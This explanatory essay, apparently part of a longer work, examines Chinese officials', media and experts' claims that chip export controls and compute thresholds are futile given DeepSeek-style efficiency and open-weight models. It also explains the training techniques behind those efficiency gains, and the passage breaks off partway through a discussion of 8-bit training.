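# Chinese arguments that algorithmic efficiency and open models make compute controls futile

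## What are compute controls, and why did DeepSeek put them in doubt?

Compute controls are laws that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. DeepSeek, a young Chinese company, put both approaches in doubt in the winter of 2024–25, when it published two models that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, cost little to train by the company's account, and were free to download. Since then Chinese officials, state media, company leaders and scholars have argued that limits on computing power cannot work.

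Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on modelling national AI power, describes FLOP as a stock and FLOPS as a flow. A chip running at one petaFLOPS, a quadrillion operations a second, performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip more than 300 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in twelve days if none had to wait for another. In practice they do wait, because each chip needs results from the others, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips.

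An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training finds good values for them by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the numbers after each error. Inference is running the finished model for users. A developer pays for a training run once, while inference costs grow with use. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model, and often adapt it, on their own hardware. The training data and source code may still be private, as the Bank of Italy economist Taboga notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it and needs only enough chips for inference.

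### Two kinds of control and the assumption behind them

An export control denies chips to a country, regardless of what the buyer plans to build. Here it is meant to leave Chinese developers as a group with less computing power than American ones. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute written into a law, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Developers may exceed it, but those who do take on legal duties.

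Export controls and compute thresholds can fail in different ways, so an argument that defeats one may not defeat the other. Export controls fail if Chinese labs build and deploy strong AI at scale with the chips they still have. A threshold fails if a developer in any country trains a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, or if the model ends up with people against whom the law can't be enforced.

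Both assume that strong AI needs scarce hardware that somebody can count. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the usual argument, which goes back to a 2024 paper, that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of firms control chip design, manufacture and the critical equipment. Governments have no such advantages in controlling the other ingredients of AI. They cannot count ideas at a border, and any lab can use a training method it reads in a research paper.

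Thresholds also assume that the amount of compute indicates a model's ability. This assumption rests on the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) accepts compute as a reasonable proxy for capability on these grounds, but lists problems with it. There is no agreed way to measure the compute behind a given model, companies do not always disclose or even track the figure, and a developer can substitute inference compute for training compute by letting a model work longer on each answer.

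The weakness that matters most for the Chinese arguments is that export controls can reduce only physical compute, and a threshold counts only physical compute. What a lab gets out of its chips also depends on how well it uses them, so researchers define effective compute as physical compute times algorithmic efficiency. A lab with 10,000 chips can match a rival with 30,000 if its methods are three times as efficient.

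### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so that China could not manufacture its own. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules chiefly by citing military uses, from weapons development to faster battlefield decisions, but also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses.

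DeepSeek got its chips through a loophole in the rules, which banned a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on interviews with officials, the government expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. The government also assumed that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, would need years to design a new chip that exceeded only one of the limits.

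Nvidia could comply without designing a new chip. Its chips contain electrical fuses, which let the company switch off a defective part after manufacture and still sell the rest. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the links without reducing the processing power, and could legally sell the resulting A800 in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the link speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took some minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not act until October 2023. In the twelve months before that, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that sum includes chips with little use in AI.

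BIS closed the loophole on 17 October 2023. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), link speed no longer counted, and a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on performance density, which relates processing power to the size of the chip. BIS also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries and branches of Chinese companies. The new rules ended legal sales of the H800. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

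From 2025 onwards the United States both tightened and loosened its controls. That January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia (2025) reported to its investors that on 9 April the government told it the H20 now needed a licence as well. The company took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use. By August the government was approving H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the proceeds.

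In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. BIS put this into a rule on 15 January 2026, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping such chips to China, and gave no reason.

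A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in Malaysia or elsewhere, without the chip ever entering China. BIS (2026) presented its most recent rule as a way to stop such remote access from getting round existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

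Chinese labs have therefore faced quite different restrictions in different years. Until late 2023 they could buy chips close to the best in the world. After that they could buy mostly chips suited to inference, though for part of 2026 some labs could buy the H200. How much a model counts as evidence against the controls depends on which chips its developer trained it on and when the developer got them.

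### DeepSeek and its successors

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The fund had bought more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls began. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. In late December 2024 the company published V3, a general-purpose model. It reported that it had trained V3 on H800s and that the chip time for the final run cost under $6 million.

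R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, only the previous September. Taboga finds that R1 was broadly level with o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek provided the weights for free and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1.

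Investors took several days to react. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares closed that day 17% below Friday's price, a loss of more than $600 billion. The main American index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 lost only 1.5% and shares in Meta, which buys AI chips in bulk, rose. To Taboga, this pattern suggests investors concluded that chipmakers' sales forecasts were too high if a developer could train and serve a model like R1 for a small fraction of the usual cost. He treats the figures as descriptive only, because companies were reporting earnings during the same days.

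It turned out to be a bad forecast. Nvidia's revenue rose to $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026, from $44 billion a year earlier. Cheaper AI led people to use far more of it, and reasoning models need more computation for each task.

The same inference carried over to policy almost at once. If about 2,000 deliberately weakened chips were enough for V3, withholding better ones might achieve little. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed this in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* the day after the fall. Sheehan attributed the shock to DeepSeek having worked "quickly, cheaply, and openly", and thought the efficiency was probably a side effect of the export controls. Winter-Levy expected the release to strengthen the view that the controls do not matter or have backfired, but he disagreed with it. He pointed out that DeepSeek had bought most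 of its chips while they were still legal, and that the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023.

Winter-Levy also distinguished two hopes for export controls. The ambitious hope was that they would prevent China from training any highly capable model, and he conceded that DeepSeek had cast doubt on it. The modest hope was that they would slow China in building a broad AI industry and spreading powerful systems through its economy and military. One impressive model is little evidence against the modest hope, because serving a model to very many people takes far more computing power than training it. Much of the later dispute arises because critics refute the ambitious hope and defenders respond by defending the modest one.

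DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Three months later, on 16 July, another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (R1 had 671 billion) and weights scheduled for public release. K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American share indices fell by about as much as they had in January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the largest losses in Taboga's comparison were at two other Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol but several times as much as some slightly weaker models. Taboga concludes that K3 showed investors that there was another credible supplier, rather than a cheaper way of making AI. R1 is therefore better evidence that a lab can do a great deal with few chips, while K3 is better evidence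 that Chinese developers will give away models close to the frontier.

These events led to three claims. The backfire claim is that export controls caused China's efficiency gains, because labs that could not buy enough chips had to find ways to use fewer. The substitution claim is that better algorithms can replace the missing chips, so a country with less hardware can still keep up. The diffusion claim is that neither export controls nor thresholds can restrict capability once a model's weights are openly released, because anyone can download the finished model and no government can recall the copies.

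## What do Chinese officials, media and experts claim?

Chinese officials, journalists, executives and scholars have made all three claims, in stronger and weaker forms. The strong form is that American controls achieve nothing. The weak form is that the controls do hold China back, but do the United States and its allies more harm than good. A few bad years for Chinese labs would refute the strong form, but the weak form could survive them because it depends on the balance of harms and benefits over a much longer period.

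Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the strong form at a press conference in New York in early February 2025, about a week after the fall in Nvidia's shares. He was answering a question about DeepSeek and cooperation on AI. According to Global Times' *From Huawei, Tiktok, to Deepseek* (2025), he said the stir over DeepSeek showed that technological containment and restrictions do not work, and that the United States above all should learn this. "Never underestimate the ingenuity of Chinese scientists and engineers," he added. (Global Times is a nationalist newspaper that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official paper, and has Chinese and English editions.)

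Fu also asked how many more bans Washington wanted after Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek. His list mixes chip controls, which limit what a Chinese lab can build, with product bans, which limit where a Chinese company can sell. Chinese critics of US policy often conflate the two, although evidence about one has little bearing on the other.

China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, has printed both forms of the argument. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, then softened the wording. The newspaper responded on 21 May with *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025), which declared that the chip war had failed to curb China's high-tech development. On 22 May 2026, it published *Restrictions serve no party's interest* (2026), which took the weak form. This article conceded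 that the controls might disrupt markets in the short term and would "continue to pose challenges", but argued that the United States was also hurting itself, since it could miss opportunities in a chip market that may reach $1.5 trillion by 2030.

The strong form is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The controls could have done this only by causing a real shortage, so anyone who credits them with China's efficiency concedes that they had some effect. Both claims can hold only if the gain in skill later made up for the missing chips, and few of the speakers try to show that it did.

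### The backfire claim

At his press conference during the annual session of China's legislature on 7 March 2025, foreign minister Wang Yi claimed that blockades backfire. CGTN, the state broadcaster for foreign audiences, had asked him about DeepSeek and technological competition with the United States. According to the foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), Wang admitted that the journey "has not been smooth" and complained of unjustified suppression from abroad, but said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He placed DeepSeek in a line of national achievements from atomic bombs, missiles and satellites to the space programme, 5G and quantum computing.

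The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because a state with a modest number of warheads already has most of what it wanted from them, whereas AI becomes more useful as more people and machines can run it. Winter-Levy's modest hope for the controls is compatible with every breakthrough on Wang's list.

Wang did not explain how a blockade produces a breakthrough, but Chinese journalists had already offered an explanation. Xinmin (2025), a Shanghai news weekly, argued on 24 February that the chip rules had unexpectedly set off "reverse innovation" by forcing Chinese companies to stop accumulating computing power and start getting more out of what they had. The magazine concluded that Washington could neither completely cut off the flow of hardware nor hold back leaps in algorithmic efficiency. Global Times' *What US should grasp from DeepSeek's technological leap* made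 the causal claim more sarcastically, presenting DeepSeek's success as an example of the blockade's "effect". Both articles infer the cause from the order of events, without considering whether DeepSeek would have cut its costs anyway, as companies generally try to do.

Huawei's leaders also claim that American restrictions backfired, but their argument is about the chip industry rather than algorithms. The company has been under restrictions since May 2019, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* reported on 3 June 2026 that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, had thanked the United States while explaining the origins of a new chip architecture called LogicFolding. In the fuller version in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman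 thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, Xu said Huawei would not have done such work if Washington had not forced it to, and that he was "grateful to the US for enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow".

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, was similarly upbeat in an interview he gave The New York Times that October, published on 26 November. "Pass on our thanks to him," he said of President Trump, and he predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, compared this prediction with an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Ren may be right that the sanctions spurred Chinese chipmaking, but on this estimate Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's.

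If the controls taught Chinese labs to use fewer chips, compute matters less than Washington thought. But if they taught Chinese companies to make chips, compute may matter as much as ever, and the controls fail because the shortage ends. Tom's Hardware points out that Beijing also ordered Chinese technology companies to buy domestic chips. Some of Huawei's growth is therefore due to Chinese policy rather than the controls. The same article estimates that the chip ban delayed Chinese AI by a few years, which is compatible with the weak form of the backfire claim but not the strong one.

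### The substitution claim

Wu Yanjun, of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the country's main state research body, made the substitution claim in the academy's bulletin. *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (Wu, 2025) credits DeepSeek's cheap training and inference with breaking the monopoly and blockade of high-end computing power. It describes the method as using software to make up for hardware (以软补硬), spreading the model through open source, and putting the ecosystem first.

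Li Guojie, also of CAS and one of China's most senior computer scientists, challenged the assumption behind the controls in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Reflections on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek") (Li, 2025). He wrote that DeepSeek had destroyed the superstitions that enormous computing power and investment are the only way to develop AI and that whoever leads in chip manufacturing will dominate AI. But he did not claim that chips are dispensable. The new period he described, in which better algorithms and model designs come first, still includes raising computing power "rationally".

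Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more cautious. In March 2025, Wang wrote only that DeepSeek's performance and free release seemed to cast a shadow over America's technological monopoly and its investors' hopes of profit, in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era") (Wang, 2025).

Ren Zhengfei's version of the substitution argument became the most famous, and it is mostly about hardware. In an interview that People's Daily put on its front page on 10 June 2025, he says, "Our single chips are still a generation behind the U.S." (translation of People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is*, 2025). He says Huawei compensates in three ways. It uses "math for physics", meaning better methods of calculation where it cannot make better circuits. It uses "non-Moore's Law approaches" in place of Moore's law, the long-running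 trend of manufacturers fitting more transistors on a chip. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, connects these approaches with packaging and stacking, which bundle several chips together so that they perform like a better one. Huawei also uses clusters, linking many weak chips to do the work of fewer strong ones.

Only the first of these reduces the computation needed. The others supply the same amount with more chips, or with chips assembled differently, and usually use more electricity. That may be why Ren's argument includes power supply. Caixin Global (2025), the English service of a Chinese business magazine, reported that he counted China's energy infrastructure and telecom networks among the strengths that could overcome the restrictions. This is an argument that China can obtain enough compute despite the controls, not that it needs less.

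Asia Times quoted him as saying in the same conversation that there was "no need to worry about the chip issue", because stacking and clustering could bring computing results level with the most advanced in the world. When discussing the missing generation, however, he said only that the results were practical. He also thought the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements.

*中国AI的当下与未来* ("The present and future of China's AI"), a later article on the technology site of Huanqiu (环球网), the Chinese name of Global Times, makes a narrower version of the substitution claim that is easier to defend. It acknowledges that China is a hardware generation behind, but argues that R1 proved better algorithms can raise a model's maximum performance under a given limit on compute. This is almost certainly true, but it also applies to American labs, which have a higher limit, so it does not follow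 that China can catch up this way.

The Global Times published a Chinese-language commentary on 12 November 2026, two days after several members of Congress had again called for tighter chip controls. *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (roughly, "The US is tightening AI chip restrictions on China, so why is China opening its technology doors?") gives ForgeKernel as an example of software making up for hardware. ForgeKernel, a system from the Chinese company ModelBest that builds on research with Tsinghua University, uses AI to write kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a model's basic operations. A bad kernel leaves much of the chip idle. The AI tests each kernel on the actual chip and revises it based on the results. Li Yuxuan, a scientist at ModelBest, said this cuts the time needed to adapt software to a new chip from months to days.

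ForgeKernel took first place in Huawei's official kernel rankings and in Nvidia's, and ModelBest then released it publicly. For a country with a limited number of chips, such a tool is like having extra hardware. But anyone with Nvidia chips can download it too, so a lab that publishes its efficiency gains also helps better-equipped rivals. Open release can therefore weaken the substitution claim even as it supports the diffusion claim.

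### The diffusion claim

China's government presents releasing models openly as generosity as well as defence. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief of 1 April on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce, credited DeepSeek with opening a "second path" for developing large models, and recommended using open source to spread AI more widely and equally. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Xi was offering a reason to welcome the failure of the controls, without making the diffusion claim himself.

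The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, made the claim outright in an editorial, *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026). It appeared on 28 July, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property and threatened sanctions. The editorial praised new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, arguing mainly that they were cheap, good and easy to adapt. It disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

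*How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a Global Times report of 1 September 2026, contains the most careful reasoning about diffusion. It draws on interviews with Wang Shouyang, a senior researcher at CAS, and his colleagues Huang Difang and Liu Meng. Wang's team said Chinese open models already led the world in diffusion. The team thought Washington would like to block them but feared that a blanket ban would be hard to enforce and would anger the many American companies that use them to save money. Chen Jing, of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, a think tank, added that open source is "decentralized, irreversible and broadly accessible", which makes "hard sanctions" technically unworkable.

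Chen's point about copying is sound, but he was discussing restrictions on using Chinese models, not restrictions on chips. Wang's team also described how the United States could slow adoption without a ban. Security audits, hostile reports and hints of future rules could create a "chilling effect" in which company lawyers avoid Chinese models. If that works, a model could lose many of its users even though it cannot be recalled.

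In support of the claim, Global Times' *Western vilification won't slow growth of China's AI* (2 August 2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and had overtaken American ones. It also cited a figure from China's industry ministry of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, the six most popular models were all Chinese.

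These figures are good evidence that the models have spread widely, but they do not show that compute has stopped mattering, since users still need chips to run them. Even the November commentary includes an example of this need. In October 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, trained 47 university teachers from 34 countries to work with open AI software. Zhu Qigang, who works on open source there, said a shortage of computing power was still the teachers' biggest difficulty. Some had learned the methods but could not count on steady access to chips once they got home.

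The Global Times editorial of 20 October 2026, *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights*, makes all three claims. It makes the backfire claim in describing companies that have grown used to "forging ahead under pressure", and the substitution claim in referring to the optimisation of algorithms under chip restrictions. Its tone on diffusion is triumphant: "If you close the door, we will open ours even wider". The editorial uses the strong form throughout, and says the American ban has "done nothing to slow the progress of China's large language models".

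But the ban in question covered DeepSeek's products, not chips. A US Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July and published on 19 October, told civilian federal agencies to remove those products from their systems. Nobody could expect this to slow DeepSeek's research, so the company's progress since July is no evidence about export controls. The writers' other evidence is uneven. They give about $6 million as the training cost of "an R1-class model", though that was DeepSeek's figure for the final run of V3. To support their claim that DeepSeek has overtaken the top American models, they cite its first place among open models in one web development ranking, where it also beat Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7. Neither of those two models led the general index on which Kimi K3 came third in July.

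### Foreign witnesses

Chinese newspapers often make the case by quoting foreigners, especially American and European businessmen. China Daily's May 2025 editorial relied on Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had told CNN, "We made clear to them that they needed to make their own chips". Gates thought China was making great progress at this. The editorial also quoted his view that neither the United States nor China would get substantially ahead of the other in AI. That view supports the newspaper's appeal for cooperation better than its boast that the chip war had made China advance faster.

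China Daily's May 2026 article making the weak form of the argument opens with Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips. He compared the restrictions to leaving someone in a desert without food, and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" China Daily concluded that China would learn to supply itself. But Fouquet's question was about how long that would take, and defenders of the controls who hope only to slow China down could ask the same. Fouquet has unusually good knowledge of how hard the machines are to copy, but he also has a commercial reason to stress the futility of American and Dutch restrictions, because they cost ASML sales in China.

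Chinese media also cite foreign executives and academics. China Daily presented Ren's interview alongside remarks by Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who had long argued that cutting China off would only create competitors. Xinmin cited Alexandr Wang, founder of the American data company Scale AI, for the idea that DeepSeek had opened an era of efficiency. China Daily also featured foreign academics such as Simon (2025), who praised high performance at "dramatically lower costs" in *DeepSeek a wake-up call for global AI industry*. A reader in Washington may trust Gates or Huang more than a Chinese editorial writer. But newspapers selected these quotations because they support the argument, so they don't show how many foreign experts disagree.

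Gao and Huang instead quoted opponents, including Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Ball had recommended creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models rather than banning them. This supports the report's thesis more strongly than a quotation from an ally would, since Ball was recommending the policy that Wang's team described.

### Chinese experts with reservations

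Some of the same people qualify these claims when they discuss practical problems. Li Guojie submitted a review of AI computing in mid-December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released V3. In that review, *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*, Li (2025) already asked whether returns from ever more compute had reached a ceiling, so his doubts about the American approach predated V3. But he also asked how China could overcome its compute shortage. Jiang, in *Top scientist urges China to develop alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software*, reported that Li considered CUDA, the software platform on which programmers write most AI code for Nvidia chips, a significant advantage for the company and one that China needed to match.

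Li Yuxuan of ModelBest made a similar admission in the November commentary. He said that making a chip is only the first step, and that Chinese chips have suffered from software too unpolished to bring out their full performance. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, clearly regards outside pressure on China's compute supply as real. He described the country as moving from coping with that pressure to building a system with several technologies and suppliers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had gone further in 2024, when he said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

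The bluntest reservations come from inside Huawei. Xu Zhijun and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, took questions from reporters at the company's conference in Shanghai in September 2026. The business outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) published a transcript, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. Xu believed that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in the Chinese market, as far as anyone could count. But he said Huawei was still far from meeting domestic demand, and the state of Chinese manufacturing limited each individual chip. Asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese labs to train on Ascend, Xu replied that persuasion might matter less than how many chips the company could supply.

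Liao did not expect better algorithms to reduce the need for hardware. He thought that within two years six or seven leading Chinese labs would be aiming to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, several times the size of Kimi K3. Huawei was already deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips for work on that scale. A chip company has a commercial interest in predicting that customers will need more chips. But if Liao is right about the labs' plans, the labs do not believe that efficiency has replaced compute.

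The same day, a reporter asked Xu for Huawei's view of a recent call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow development of the most advanced models. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu said the leading American companies had more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how far their models had come. He said Chinese developers needed to speed up until they too could feel the risks. This is hard to reconcile with the following month's editorial, which claimed that DeepSeek had already left its American rivals behind.

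Another reservation concerns originality. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at CAS, discussed DeepSeek in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Liberation Daily, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One heading describes the achievement as going "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (Huang, 2025) similarly describes a Chinese path "from 1 to 10", as opposed to the step from 0 to 1. Going from 0 to 1 means making the original invention, and the later steps mean improving it and scaling it up. A country that excels at the later steps may follow the leaders at low cost, but it still depends on others to use the compute and make the first discovery.

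### Audiences and purposes

The speakers' audiences suggest what they wanted. Fu Cong and Wang Yi addressed foreign governments, and both moved quickly from DeepSeek to cooperation and the needs of poorer countries. Fu wanted no more bans. Wang offered to share Chinese innovations, which makes the controls look selfish as well as useless. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar of international political economy, has been franker about what China stands to gain. In *China's AI Strategy*, he urges Beijing to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, using Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside.

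Ren's interview appeared during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in London. CGTN (2025) noted that technology restrictions were a key agenda item, and Lim saw the US commerce secretary's presence as a sign that some controls might be negotiable. If China seems able to manage without American chips, it does not have to offer much in return for them. The interview also reassured readers in China, where Huawei has to convince customers that clusters of weaker chips are good enough.

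By the summer of 2026, the English-language Global Times was also writing for foreign companies that already used Chinese models and had begun to worry about the legal risk. For these companies, the argument that open source is unstoppable is partly commercial advice, since it implies that a model is safer to build on if nobody can withdraw it.

People with a commercial stake in the controls can still be right about their effects. Huawei profits when the controls keep Nvidia out of China, so Xu has a real reason to be thankful for them, and he would know better than most people whether they helped Chinese suppliers grow. Nvidia and ASML gain when governments lift restrictions, and their executives make much the same argument. None of these speakers settles how much of China's progress would have happened without the controls, or how much more progress there would have been.

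## How did Chinese labs train strong models with less compute?

Chinese labs built mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the model to process each piece of text. This design accounts for most of the gap in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model from the American company Meta at the time. DeepSeek's other techniques reduced the time that weakened chips sat idle, saved memory and made the finished model cheap to run.

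A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute in a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so it slightly underestimates the compute used.

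V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11.5 times as much. The two companies used almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters.

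Chip time is a separate check on the formula. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours for V3 (a GPU is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and a GPU hour is one such chip running for an hour). Meta reported 30.84 million for Llama, 11.1 times as many, which is close to what the formula predicts. Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models* drew attention to this comparison when V3 came out.

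### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes the token by itself. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters, and a dense model such as Llama uses all of those parameters for every token.

A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of V3's layers have 256 such experts, eight of which process any given token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. As a result, V3 uses 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

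Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training learns faster, scores higher and receives still more, while others get none and stop learning. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the system slightly lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones.

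The design saves arithmetic but not memory. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory in case the router picks them, and at one byte each they would not fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte H800s. The design therefore suits a company with a large cluster much better than a hobbyist with one chip.

The comparison with Llama also overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in an AI newsletter, remarked that the numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs". But Meta had chosen a dense model because dense models are simpler and more stable to train. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, as Google had announced in February 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 did. Much of the elevenfold gap therefore comes from the choice of design rather than a difference between the two countries, since both designs were known in the United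 States.

### Keeping the H800 busy

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips, so in nearly every layer each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts, and the results had to travel back. The H800 was poorly suited to this heavy traffic. It calculates as fast as the H100 but, according to Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, has only half the bandwidth between chips in a server. DeepSeek found that communication between servers would take about as long as calculation, so without a remedy the chips would have been idle about half the time.

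DeepSeek's solution was to have chips calculate and transfer data at the same time. It divided the model's layers among groups of chips and passed small batches of text through the groups in sequence. Each batch goes forward through the layers to produce predictions, then backward to work out the adjustments to the model. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of the sequence, so each group of chips usually has one batch going forward and another going backward. While the tokens of one batch are in transit, the chips calculate on the other.

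DeepSeek also limited traffic between servers by sending each token to experts on at most four of them, and it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data transfers. DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the model's parameters, but this added little to the memory used per chip because the experts were spread across so many chips.

Another saving came from using shorter numbers. Developers usually trained with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and a chip can in principle multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a group is very large, scaling the group to fit it rounds the small ones to zero.

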